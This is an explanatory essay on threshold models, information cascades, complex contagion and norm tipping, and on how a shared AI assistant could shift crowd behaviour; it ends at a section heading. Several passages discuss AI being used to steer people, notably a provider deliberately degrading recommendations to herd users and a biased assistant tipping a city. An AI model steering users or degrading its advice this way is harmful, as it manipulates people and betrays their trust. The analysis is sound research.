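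Exactly at the critical point, half of very large crowds tip. Fewer than half of smaller crowds tip, and the shortfall shrinks so slowly with size that Ishikawa and Fontanari could still see it in simulations of ten million people. This pattern fits Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, in which a quarter of groups tipped.

By the same reasoning, the tipping point of 0.343 in the clustered population would vary between crowds drawn from it. Across crowds of 10,000 people, the nudge needed would vary by about 0.24 points either way, and a few crowds would tip with no nudge at all. Across crowds of a million, it would vary by only about 0.02 points. Sampling therefore makes the tipping point uncertain in a town but hardly affects it in a large country, if everyone there responds to the same national level of participation.

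### Many communities, each with its own tipping point

People usually respond to their own town, workplace, profession or circle of friends, and a shared AI system would nudge all these communities at once. Some may be close to tipping, though most probably are not, and nobody knows which ones are.

Suppose there are 1,000 communities, and the nudge needed to tip them is spread evenly from 0 to 50 points. (This would be the case if thresholds within each community had a standard deviation of 12 and the communities' mean thresholds were spread evenly from about 25 to 75.) A nudge of 0.35 points tips about seven communities, 0.7 points tips about 14, and one point tips about 20. Participation in each tipped community rises from around 6 percent to nearly 100, but average participation across all 1,000 rises by about 0.7, 1.4 and 2 percentage points, respectively.

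The average changes in a straight line with the size of the nudge, just as it would in a society with no tipping points where each one-point nudge moved behaviour by two points. A national survey or experiment that reported only averages could not distinguish the two societies. Data on separate communities could, because without tipping points every community changes slightly, while with them seven change completely and 993 hardly change. Removing the nudge might not be enough to return those seven communities to their old behaviour.

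The straight line depends on the tipping points being evenly spread. If 200 of the communities had tipping points between 1 and 1.5 points, perhaps because they shared a law or a history, raising the nudge from 1 to 1.5 points would lift the national average by almost 20 points.

This result also depends on the communities not influencing one another. Suppose instead that each community that tips lowers the others' thresholds by 0.025 points through its example. Each point of nudge tips 20 communities, so each community that tips will tip half of another on average. The response formula then applies to communities as it did to individuals, with f equal to 0.5, and the number that tip rises from seven to 14. If each example lowered the others' thresholds by 0.05 points, f would be 1, and a nudge that tipped a handful of communities could set off a chain through most of the rest.

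## What happens when many people consult the same AI about the same question?

In threshold models, people respond to how many others take part, whatever their reason. Often the reason is that other people's choices carry information, as when a visitor picks the busier of two restaurants. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that learning from others can mislead a crowd even if everyone reasons perfectly. The cause is an *information cascade*, a run of decisions in which people follow earlier choices or a public signal and ignore what they privately know. An AI system that everyone consults can start a cascade with its first user.

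### A cascade without AI

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains the process with an example in which people choose in turn between two options, one of which is better. Each person has a private impression of which one that is. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the impressions behind them, and nobody gains anything by conforming. Suppose each impression has a 70 percent chance of being right.

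Ann chooses first and follows her impression, so Bob can infer what it was. If his own impression agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out, and we assume he follows his own. Carol comes next. If Ann and Bob chose the same option, she should choose it too, even if her own impression points the other way, because it is outnumbered two to one. Her choice therefore gives Dan no information about her impression, so he and everyone after him are in the same position she was. If Ann and Bob chose differently, their impressions cancel out, and Carol chooses as if she were first.

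Each pair like Ann and Bob has a 49 percent chance of both being right, a 9 percent chance of both being wrong, and a 42 percent chance of disagreeing. A cascade starts only when a pair agrees, so it settles on the better option in 49 of 58 cases, or 84.5 percent of the time. On average, a cascade reflects the impressions of only 3.4 people, however many follow. If people could see one another's impressions instead, the majority view of 101 people would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

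Cascades are also fragile, because the millionth follower has no more evidence than Carol had. One public report about as reliable as a single impression is enough to make people act on their own impressions again. In a threshold model, by contrast, a larger crowd gives its members a stronger reason to stay.

### One AI prediction that everyone sees

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, added a single AI prediction to this model. They had in mind a social media platform that labels news stories as true or false, where each user sees the label and the judgments of earlier users. The outcome depends on whether the AI's prediction is stronger evidence than one person's impression. Lu and colleagues call the point where the prediction becomes stronger the *Gateway*.

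Suppose the AI is right 75 percent of the time, so the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of whatever it recommends. Ann's own impression gives odds of 7 to 3. If the two disagree, the odds are still 9 to 7 that the AI is right, so Ann follows it. Bob then learns nothing from her choice, faces the same comparison and follows the AI too, as does everyone after him. Although each person has better advice than before, the crowd is now right exactly when the AI is. That is 75 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent without the AI.

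Ann and Bob gain from the AI, since each would have been right only 70 percent of the time without it. Carol would have been right 78 percent of the time, and people after Dan even more often. Carol and everyone after her are worse off with the AI, because Ann and Bob no longer reveal what they privately think.

A shared AI also makes separate groups fail together. If 1,000 towns each form their own cascade without AI, about 155 of them settle on the worse option, and chance determines which ones. If all the towns consult the same AI, there is a 25% chance that they all settle on the worse option and a 75% chance that none do.

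The crowd's behavior changes abruptly at the Gateway, where the AI's accuracy reaches 70 percent. Just under that level, Ann acts on her own impression, and the crowd ends up agreeing with the AI about 73 percent of the time. At 70 percent accuracy, the crowd always agrees with it. The crowd overturns 62 percent of the AI's mistakes below the Gateway and none above it. The jump is partly due to the AI's yes-or-no answers. Lu and colleagues found that if the AI gives a graded score instead, the chance that the first user follows it rises smoothly with the AI's quality.

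People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy determine which side of the Gateway they are on. In one simulation, the AI was right only 55 percent of the time. The crowd was right about 77 percent of the time when users gave the AI little weight, but only 55 percent when users believed the AI's judgment was better than their own.

Whether an AI that is right 75 percent of the time harms the crowd depends on what Bob does when the evidence is balanced. Lu and colleagues assume that he copies Ann. A crowd without AI is then right only 70 percent of the time, so the AI helps. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, gives a formula for the other cases. In its experiments, people in Bob's position followed their own information 85 percent of the time.

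| How often people follow their own impression when the evidence is balanced | Crowd right without AI | Crowd right with a shared 75% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 84.5% | 75% |
| 85% of the time, as in the experiments | 81.1% | 75% |
| Half the time | 75.3% | 75% |
| Never | 70.0% | 75% |

A crowd that follows an AI can also mislead outsiders. If ten people in a row judge a story to be true, an outsider who assumes that each judged independently, with 70 percent accuracy, would put the odds that it is true at nearly 5,000 to 1. If all ten followed the AI, the odds are only 3 to 1.

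### How often people really follow the crowd

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had people guess in turn which of two urns an experimenter was using. Each person saw one private draw from the urn and heard the earlier guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where early guesses gave people reason to follow. But the sequences were only six people long, and according to Goeree and colleagues, people whose own draw contradicted a cascade still went against it more than a quarter of the time.

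Goeree and colleagues therefore ran sequences of 20 and 40 people. The theory predicted that virtually every sequence would produce one cascade that lasted to the end. All 322 sequences produced a cascade, but only 25 lasted. The rest broke, often several times, and 84 percent of the people who broke them held a draw that contradicted the crowd. Breaks therefore carried information and helped correct mistakes. When a wrong cascade broke, it gave way to a right one more than 21 percent of the time, while right cascades gave way to wrong ones less than 6 percent of the time.

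One reason cascades break is that people demand strong evidence before they abandon their own view. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments. The average player went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. Weizsäcker estimated that when following others was the better choice, players earned on average only 53 percent of what they could have. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, object to the way he estimated payoffs, so the exact figures are open to dispute. But Huck and Oechssler (1999) found a similar reluctance in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, where the rule "follow your own signal" explained players' choices much better than correct reasoning about probabilities did.

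The 2-to-1 rule also fits the pattern in the long sequences. When draws are 56 percent accurate, the odds are 5 to 4 that a draw contradicting two matching earlier guesses is wrong, and 3 percent of sequences had a lasting cascade. At 67 percent accuracy, the odds are 2 to 1 and the share was 13 percent. At 75 percent accuracy, the odds are 3 to 1 and the share was 93 percent, although that figure comes from a single session of 30 sequences.

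This reluctance could change the result for the shared AI. If Ann needs odds of 2 to 1 before she gives up an impression that is 70 percent likely to be right, the AI has to be about 82 percent accurate to persuade her on its own. With a 75 percent accurate AI, she acts on her own impression and so reveals it. Later people follow the AI as soon as one person's impression supports it, and reject it only when impressions against it outnumber those in favour by four. Such a crowd would be right about 88 percent of the time, more often than the AI alone or the crowd without the AI. This calculation assumes that everyone knows how the people before them decided and treats the AI's advice as cautiously as other people's guesses.

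### How much weight people give an AI

Lu and colleagues checked the second assumption against an earlier experiment on fake news. The experiment had 480 sequences of 11 people, each of whom judged whether a news story was real after seeing the judgments of those before them. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, people saw an AI's verdict before forming their own impression, and in the rest they saw it afterwards. The AI was right about 75 percent of the time, and people on their own were right about 51.5 percent of the time.

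Users who knew these figures would always have followed the AI, but the first person in a sequence agreed with it only about 65 percent of the time. All 11 people agreed with it in only 4 percent of sequences when its verdict came first and 12 percent when it came afterwards. When the AI was right, the majority was right in 71 percent of sequences. When it was wrong, the majority was right in only 33 to 38 percent, compared with roughly 54 percent without AI. The AI helped these crowds overall, with the majority right in about 62 percent of sequences.

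Lu and colleagues estimated from people's choices how much weight they gave each piece of information. The average user gave the AI's verdict about half the weight of their own impression (95 percent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67), which by this measure puts them below the Gateway. The verdict counted for as much as three or four earlier users' judgments when people saw it after forming an impression, and about six when they saw it before. But about 20 percent of users belonged to a group that gave the AI more weight than their own impression, and would follow it whatever they privately thought. About 46 percent relied mainly on themselves, and the rest did not fit clearly into either group.

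The model also assumes that people's private impressions are independent, which was not true of these stories. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12 percent on some stories to 100 percent on others, and about a third of the sequences went against the AI whether or not it was right. Some stories probably seemed true, or seemed false, to most readers, so a crowd can share a mistake even without AI.

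### Giving people different AI signals

If the problem is that everyone sees the same prediction, one remedy is to show people different ones. Lu and colleagues simulated this with sequences of 60 users whose own impressions were right 70 percent of the time. Most users gave the AI too little weight, and 40 percent gave it too much. When everyone saw the same prediction from an AI that was right 85 percent of the time, the crowd was also right 85 percent of the time. Giving each user a separate prediction of the same accuracy raised the crowd's accuracy to 99 percent. With an AI that was right 60 percent of the time, separate predictions raised it from 77 to 88 percent.

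These gains require predictions with independent errors. Asking one model the same question many times would not produce such predictions, and models from different companies also share some errors, so a real system would gain less.

Lu and colleagues also simulated calling in a human expert whenever a crowd was slow to agree, since people take longer to accept a wrong prediction. This worked well if users gave the AI little weight. But in the mixed crowd, users who trusted the AI too much often decided the outcome immediately, and with the stronger AI the simulation called in the expert in only 13 percent of sequences.

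Giving people different signals would not protect them from a provider with an interest in the outcome. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models an AI that gives each person a private recommendation and can choose how accurate to make it. The AI cannot lie, and users know how accurate their recommendations are. If earlier choices suggest a 60 percent chance that a restaurant is good, a customer with a 70 percent accurate recommendation will follow it, whether it is for or against. A provider that wants customers to go regardless can make the recommendation only 55 percent accurate, and everyone will then follow the earlier customers. The paper proves that under some conditions a biased provider does best by making its recommendations less accurate, even though this costs money.

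### When people also want to match one another

In cascade models, people care only about being right. In practice, they often also want to do roughly what others do, which gives them another reason to rely on information they know others have seen.

Suppose freelancers are deciding what to charge. Each has a private estimate of the right rate, and all have seen the same AI estimate, which is as reliable as their own. A freelancer who cares only about charging the right rate should give the two estimates equal weight. One who also wants to stay close to what others charge should lean towards the AI's estimate, because it helps predict their prices as well as the right rate. In a standard economic model, where the loss from a mismatch grows with its square, the weight on the AI's estimate is 1/(2 − r), where r is the share of the freelancer's concern that goes to matching others. The weight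 is 50 percent when r is 0, 67 percent when r is 0.5, and 83 percent when r is 0.8.

If the AI's estimate is 10 percent too high, the average price is therefore 5, 6.7 or 8.3 percent too high, respectively, even though everyone behaves sensibly and nobody believes that the AI is better informed than they are. The amplification is smooth, however, and when the estimates are equally reliable, the desire to match others can at most double the effect.

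### An AI that learns from the beliefs it shapes

The AI's signal can also come from the crowd itself. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that trains on people's current beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Each person starts with one noisy estimate of some quantity. In each round, they average the beliefs of the people they listen to and mix in the AI's output. Everyone eventually reaches the same belief, a weighted average of the starting estimates. Ideally, each person's estimate would count equally.

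Even without AI, segregation can give a larger group more influence than its share of the population. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and people are five times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to someone outside it. The larger group has 67 percent of the people, but by the model's formulas its estimates have 76 percent of the influence. Now suppose everyone gives 30 percent of the weight in forming their beliefs to an AI that keeps half of its previous output in each round. If 90 percent of the AI's training weight is on the larger group, that group's influence rises to 84 percent. If the AI weights the two groups by their size, the larger group's influence falls to about 70.5 percent, closer to its share of the population.

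The speed of retraining also affects the larger group's influence. If an AI trains on each group in proportion to its size, that influence falls to about 68 percent when the AI retrains slowly, keeping nine-tenths of its previous output in each round, but only to about 71 percent when it keeps one-tenth. A slow AI preserves more of what people thought before they influenced one another.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if an AI updates faster than a threshold speed, essentially no choice of training weights improves on having no AI across the whole range of plausible societies. Below that speed, some choices do. The test is demanding because the same weights have to work for every level of reliance on the AI and for a wide range of segregation. With groups of these sizes, the theorem's range includes societies where people are more than 40 times as likely to be connected to someone in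 their own group as to someone outside it.

The threshold determines whether a safe design exists, but crossing it does not make beliefs jump. In the example, where the AI keeps half of its output, each extra percentage point of training weight on the larger group adds about 0.6 points to that group's influence, whatever the starting weight. A mild bias in the training data therefore biases people's final beliefs only mildly, unlike the sudden change at the Gateway.

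Acemoglu and colleagues also compared one AI for everyone with specialised systems, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of a topic. The specialised systems improved learning on every topic, as long as each group relied on its own system more than the other group did. Replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one topic. But nobody in the model receives new information after the start, so experience never corrects the shared belief. When people soon find out whether they were right, such as about whether a restaurant is good, the distortion would probably fade.

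## Can AI assistants help spread behaviour that people adopt only after repeated encouragement?

One trusted prediction may be enough to change someone's mind about a news story. People usually need more encouragement to join a strike or abandon a family custom, and many wait until several others they know have done so. Sociologists call spread that requires encouragement from several sources *complex contagion*, whereas a *simple contagion*, such as a cold or a football score, needs only one contact. If people counted an AI assistant as one of these sources, behaviour that now spreads with difficulty could spread much more easily.

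### Why the shape of a network matters

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, gave four reasons why people might wait for more than one other person to act before adopting a behaviour. An action like a strike may pay off only if enough people take part. A surprising claim may seem credible only after several people confirm it. Doctors, for example, were reluctant to adopt new treatments until they saw colleagues using them. A new fashion may look illegitimate until friends adopt it. And emotion can build up in a crowd.

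Granovetter argued in 1973 that things spread fastest through acquaintances who connect distant social circles. Centola and Macy showed that these *long ties* can fail when people need contact with more than one adopter. In a ring where each person knows the two nearest people on either side, suppose one person swaps a neighbour for a friend on the far side. A cold can cross the ring through that one tie, but a behaviour that requires two contacts can't, because the distant friend knows only one adopter. Crossing takes three ties between the same two places. Two connect one person on the far side to two adopters, and the third connects that person's neighbour to one adopter, so the neighbour also knows two once the first person adopts. If people need three contacts, crossing takes six ties, and if they need four, it takes ten.

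Random ties rarely land so close together. Moving a tie also weakens the local chain, and on this ring, losing a single local tie can break it. But the ring is an extreme case. If everyone has ten contacts instead of four, Centola and Macy's formula implies that four-fifths of the ties between adjacent neighbourhoods are spare, so moving a few of them would speed up even a complex contagion.

Clustered networks, in which a person's contacts also know one another, provide the overlapping ties that a complex contagion needs. According to *Complex contagions* (2022), this may be why innovations "from farming equipment to Twitter memberships" have tended to spread geographically, although friends on Facebook can form similar overlapping ties over long distances.

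### What happened in an online health community

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the idea on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each person had six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Whenever a buddy registered for a new health forum, the participant received an email about it and an invitation to join. Participants could learn about the forum only through these emails. In each of six matched pairs of networks, one was clustered and the other was random, with the same number of buddies per person. Centola started each network with a single adopter and tracked registrations for three weeks.

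On average, registration reached 54 percent of people in the clustered networks and 38 percent in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A message from a second buddy made people significantly more likely to register, and one from a third increased the likelihood a little more. Further messages had no detectable effect, possibly because few people received that many.

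Registering took almost no effort, and Centola expected people to need more reinforcement before starting a diet or getting vaccinated. But some people registered after a single message, so the threshold was not strict even in Centola's study. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues argue in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) that such adoption below the threshold changes the conclusion about long ties. In the studies they reviewed, one more contact who had adopted multiplied the chance of adoption by less than five, so people with only one such contact still adopted fairly often.

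Eckles and colleagues changed the ring model so that people had a small chance of adopting after one contact. Occasional early adopters carry the behaviour across gaps in the local chain. Once a stretch of adopters is long enough, two of its long ties will by chance reach the same distant person, and the behaviour starts again there. In a simulated ring of 1,000 people, a chance of about 0.74 percent per round was enough for the behaviour to spread faster with long ties than without them. They also simulated spread on real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and on Facebook networks from American colleges, with a 5 percent chance of adopting after one contact. Replacing a tenth of the ties with random ones shortened the average time to reach 90 percent of people in every set of networks.

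This is a strong objection to treating long ties as weak, but it assumes that early adopters keep up the behaviour until others join them. In Centola's experiment, fewer than 15 percent of people who registered after one message returned to the forum, compared with over 30 percent after two and 40 percent after three. When a behaviour risks social disapproval, lone adopters seem even more likely to give up.

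### One extra contact in everyone's network

An assistant that people consult every day could act as an extra contact for all of them at once. One opinion model similarly represents a biased AI as an invisible neighbour of every person. Suppose people start a behaviour once two of the ten others they watch have adopted it. If the assistant also encourages it, and its encouragement counts as much as a friend's example, they need only one human contact who has adopted it. The complex contagion then becomes a simple one, which a single long tie can carry from one community to another.

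The assistant's effect is largest when adopters are rare. If each person watches ten others chosen at random and 1 percent of people have adopted, about 0.4 percent of people watch at least two adopters, but 9.6 percent watch at least one. If people need two encouragements and the assistant supplies one, the group ready to adopt becomes about 22 times larger.

In practice, only some people will ask the assistant about the behaviour, receive encouragement and count it as they would a friend's. These people are the *AI-counters*. The table shows how many people in a city of a million must start on their own initiative before the behaviour spreads to nearly everyone. With fewer starters, it stalls at a low level.

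| AI-counters (share of population) | Starters needed in a city of a million |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 6,000 |
| 2% | about 3,900 |
| 4% | about 2,300 |
| 5% | about 1,600 |
| 10% | a handful |

On average, ten people watch each adopter, so if a tenth of the population are AI-counters, each adopter brings in one more person even when adopters are very rare. At that share of AI-counters, the formula puts no limit on the response.

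A mild bias in the assistant could determine whether the behaviour spreads through this city. Suppose that 40 percent of people ask the assistant about the behaviour, and a quarter of those would count its encouragement as a friend's. If the assistant recommends the behaviour in 40 percent of conversations, 4 percent of the population receive encouragement that they count this way. If a bias raises that rate to 50 percent, 5 percent do. With 2,000 starters, the behaviour stalls at about 5,000 people without the bias and reaches almost the whole city with it. With 1,000 starters it stalls either way, and with 3,000 it spreads either way.

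Tipping is easier in this example than it would be in reality, because everyone is willing to adopt and everyone needs the same number of contacts. Clustering would also reduce the assistant's role, since a complex contagion can spread locally from two neighbours without any AI. If Eckles and colleagues are right that some people act after one contact, fewer than 6,000 starters are needed even without the assistant, so it has a smaller barrier to remove. However, a city close to the bottom of the table would need very little from the assistant.

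The result also depends on whether people pay attention to those who have not adopted. Centola and Macy distinguish thresholds based on the number of contacts who have adopted from thresholds based on the share who have. For example, a person may believe a rumour after hearing it from two people, regardless of how many others never mentioned it. But if a person stops littering only once a fifth of the neighbours have stopped, the neighbours who still litter also affect the decision.

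An extra contact has much less effect if the threshold is a share of contacts. Someone with ten contacts and a threshold of one fifth needs encouragement from two people. Adding the assistant makes eleven contacts, a fifth of which is 2.2, so the person now needs three sources. An encouraging assistant is one of the three, which leaves the number of people needed at two, while a disapproving assistant raises it to three. With 100 contacts, rounding matters less, and an encouraging assistant lowers the required share of human contacts from 20 percent to 19.2 percent. This δ of 0.8 points is within the range of a mild nudge and is enough to tip the clustered population that needed only 0.34 points.

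### Would people count an AI as a source?

Centola and Macy define complex contagion by the number of distinct sources, not the number of exposures, so an assistant that recommends something every day for a year is still one source. It could replace half of the contacts a person needs if they need two, but only a fifth if they need five.

An assistant's influence could still reach a person through several seemingly separate sources. Two chatbots from different companies may give the same advice because they share a bias, and a user who consults both could reasonably take one as confirming the other. Friends may also repeat advice from the same assistant without saying where they got it. A person who hears it from two such friends has met the requirement for two sources, although all the encouragement came from one assistant.

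The evidence that the number of sources matters more than repetition is weaker than the definition suggests. In Centola's forum experiment, each message a person received came from a different buddy, so the experiment can't show whether repetition by one source would have worked as well.

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, tested whether the same number of hostile posts has more effect coming from several accounts than from one, using AI agents in place of people. Groups of 12 agents discussed platform policies over six rounds while either one or four hostile accounts posted arguments for one side. Each agent saw the same number of hostile posts in both conditions. On a seven-step opinion scale, four accounts moved agents 0.06 points further than one account did in four smaller models, and 0.04 points less in three larger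 ones. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. The experiment gives no reason to think that spreading a message over several accounts adds to its effect on such agents, but all the models were fairly small, and people may care more than AI agents do about who is speaking.

Whether an assistant's encouragement can replace a person's probably depends on why people hesitate to adopt a behaviour. An assistant seems best suited to resolving doubts about credibility, such as whether a new app is safe or a treatment works. Its encouragement doesn't help when an action, such as a strike, works only if enough people join, because the assistant won't be taking part. It is harder to judge whether an assistant can make a behaviour seem legitimate. It can tell someone that an unusual choice is acceptable, but it is not one of the friends whose disapproval that person fears.

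On a question of fact, an AI may count as more than one contact, since its verdict outweighed several earlier users' judgments in the fake-news experiment that Lu and colleagues analysed. Behaviour may be different, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that donations rose after a chat with Claude, but the rise was no longer detectable months later.

Neither experiment tested whether encouragement from an AI can replace encouragement from a second person. A version of Centola's forum experiment could test this by giving some participants a message from one buddy and a recommendation from an assistant, and others messages from two buddies. It would also need a group that heard twice from the same buddy. Until someone finds that the assistant's recommendation works about as well as a second buddy's message, the numbers in the table are a possible outcome rather than a forecast.

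### How large a committed group has to be

An established convention is harder to change than a new website is to promote, because anyone who departs from it alone is worse off. The *critical mass* is the smallest committed group that can get the rest of a population to adopt its behaviour. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured it in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, using ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, with 194 participants in total. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used the same alternative name.

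In the five groups where the committed minority was below 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end, and those who had tried it eventually went back to the old one. In the other five groups, 72 to 100 percent of the other participants switched where the minority was 25 to 27 percent, and all of them switched where it was 31 percent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more member than the minority that failed.

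The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the tipping point in these groups lay between the two. In Centola and colleagues' model, it is 24.3 percent for large populations whose members remember about their last 12 encounters. They stress that 25 percent is not universal, and the tipping point would be lower if people had shorter memories. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 percent in theoretical models to nearly 40 percent for women in corporate leadership.

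In this model, people choose the name they expect to work best given their recent encounters, so an assistant could contribute to a critical mass if people also tried to match its language. Suppose one in ten of everyone's relevant encounters is with an assistant that always uses the new name. A committed minority of about 17 percent would then expose people to the name as often as a minority of 25 percent does without AI. If a quarter of encounters were with the assistant, it could tip the population without any committed minority. A mildly biased assistant would have less effect because it would often use the old name. The calculation best fits things like vocabulary and forms of address, which people pick up while an assistant drafts their letters.

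The committed minority in Centola and colleagues' groups worked for the researchers and risked nothing by going against the majority. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) studied groups in which ordinary participants had to take that risk. According to their description of the design in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, each of 54 groups had 20 people who repeatedly chose between two options and paid a penalty for differing from the majority. At first everyone preferred the established option. Their preferences gradually shifted until nearly everyone would have been better off with the other option, and everyone knew how this shift worked.

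The researchers varied what share of people had to switch before the rest would benefit from following. When that share was 43 percent, none of the six groups changed, and no more than 20 percent of people ever used the new option. When it was 30 or 23 percent, 11 of 12 groups changed. Their threshold model predicted that change was almost certain when the share was below about 35 percent, and that the probability quickly fell to zero above that. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 96 percent of the groups.

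In these groups, an AI nudge that lowered the required share from 43 to 40 percent would probably do nothing, while one that lowered it from 36 to 34 percent could decide the outcome. The experiment is good laboratory evidence for the jump that threshold models predict, although its incentives were designed to make people want to coordinate.

When participants could set the penalty for nonconformity, five of six groups remained stuck. Opponents of change chose high penalties first, and people who wanted change then did the same to avoid the costs of a messy transition. Ten of 12 groups escaped the 43 percent trap after learning from a poll or public information how many others wanted to change. This suggests AI could also affect a norm by changing what people believe about one another.

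### Critical mass among AI agents

AI systems increasingly interact with one another, and groups of them can also adopt and abandon conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports a similar naming experiment with groups of 24 or 48 agents, each group based on a single model. The critical mass of committed agents ranged from 2 percent of the group for Llama 3 to 67 percent for Llama 2, depending on the model and on which name was already established. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one name without any committed agents.

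The sizes differ so widely because the agents came to favour some names over others. They showed no significant preference when they first chose between the two names, but developed one as they built up a history of interactions. A test of a single assistant could therefore miss a bias that appears only in a group.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences with other models. In populations of DeepSeek agents, a committed group of 3 percent could replace one label with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. For another pair of labels, the two thresholds were 21 and 29 percent. For a third pair, the population moved in one direction by itself, and no committed group of any size could bring it back.

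Human conventions may be less lopsided. When Centola and colleagues gave the people in their model a bias towards the established name, the critical mass rose only slightly. Even so, agents' conventions could matter to people if assistants arrange meetings, negotiate prices or write to one another on their users' behalf. The 25 percent critical mass from experiments with people would then be a poor guide to how many agents it takes to change those conventions.

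## Can AI change what people think the majority believes?

In laboratory experiments by Andreoni and colleagues, polls helped many groups abandon an unwanted norm. The polls changed what people believed about one another without changing what they wanted. Outside a laboratory, few people can count how many others do or believe something, so they estimate it from friends, news, polls and, increasingly, AI.

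People respond to how many others they think are participating, so if an AI overstates participation and everyone believes it, the error acts as a shared nudge of the same size. If people move only a third of the way from their own estimate to the AI's, a three-point overstatement acts as a one-point nudge. The clustered population described earlier, which tipped at a nudge of 0.34 points, would then tip if the AI overstated participation by just over one point.

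That calculation assumes that the error lasts. Suppose everyone in the clustered population believes a false report for one day and then sees the real crowd. Unless the report put participation above about 8.6 percent, when it is really 4 percent, the people who joined would drop out again. A one-day error therefore has to be about 13 times as large as a lasting one to have the same effect. This makes an assistant that gives the same slightly wrong answer every day more dangerous than a brief rumour that is wrong by the same amount.

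### Why an unpopular government can look secure

*Preference falsification* means publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used it to explain why revolutions take even their leaders by surprise. In his model, people choose whether to side publicly with the government or the opposition. Each side rewards its supporters more as it grows, but hiding one's real view causes psychological discomfort. People ignore how their choice affects the country, because one person's stance hardly matters. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of the population they must *expect* to side with the opposition before they openly join it. Those who dislike the government most have the lowest thresholds.

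Kuran models several countries where nobody openly opposes the government. In one, if people expected 70 percent to join the opposition, only 20 percent would, and expectations would fall back to zero. No rumour could start a revolution there. In another, more people privately want change, and the tipping point is 20 percent. If people expect 15 percent to join, fewer do and the opposition fades, but if they expect 25 percent, more do and it grows until everyone has joined. An outside observer would see the same unanimous support for the government in both countries.

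Private discontent can also grow without any visible sign. In a third example, a fifth of the population fully agrees with the opposition, but everyone stays silent because each person expects to be alone.

Kuran's main historical case is Iran. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. (Afterwards people revealed their old grievances, which made the revolution look inevitable.)

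*Pluralistic ignorance* occurs when most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. It often accompanies preference falsification, since people judge the majority by what others say in public, but either can exist without the other. People in a police state may all praise the government while knowing that everyone else hates it too. Neighbours who never discuss a subject may misjudge one another's views without anyone lying. An accurate report of majority opinion can end pluralistic ignorance, but people who already know the majority's view and stay silent because they fear the police learn nothing from it.

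### What Saudi men learned about their neighbours

The best-known field test of such a report is *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020). The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and surveyed them in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. With a prize for the best guess, the men guessed on average that only 63 percent of the others in the room agreed.

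The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Of the men who saw the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23.5 percent of those who did not. The increase came from men who had underestimated support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21 to 34 percent. The rate did not change significantly among the other men, but the difference between how these two groups responded to the figure was not statistically significant.

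Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again and matched 381 of them to their earlier answers.

| What husbands reported about their wives | Not shown the figure | Shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% (11 women) | 16.2% (31 women) |
| Interviewed for one | 1.1% (2 women) | 5.8% (11 women) |
| Worked outside the home | 7.4% (14 women) | 9.4% (18 women) |

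The rise in employment could easily be due to chance, and the other two results are based on small numbers. The correction to men's beliefs also partly faded. Men who had seen the figure guessed that 57 percent of their neighbours approved, while the other men guessed 44 percent.

In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between phoning people from home and interviewing people in malls for 20 percent more pay. It told a random group of the women that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the mall job by 15 points from 18 percent, and the share who turned up to do it by 11 points from 15 percent.

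These results show roughly how strongly people respond when their view of the majority changes. Correcting the men's beliefs by an average of 24 points raised sign-ups by 8.5 points, or about a third of a point for each point of correction. A jump would require a full point for each point. The comparison is loose because the men learned how many others approved, not how many wives already worked. Still, it suggests smooth amplification in this setting.

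The misperception seems fairly robust. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated it among male and female students at King Saud University, but the pattern differed markedly on questions about how mothers' work affects the family.

### Corrections that did little

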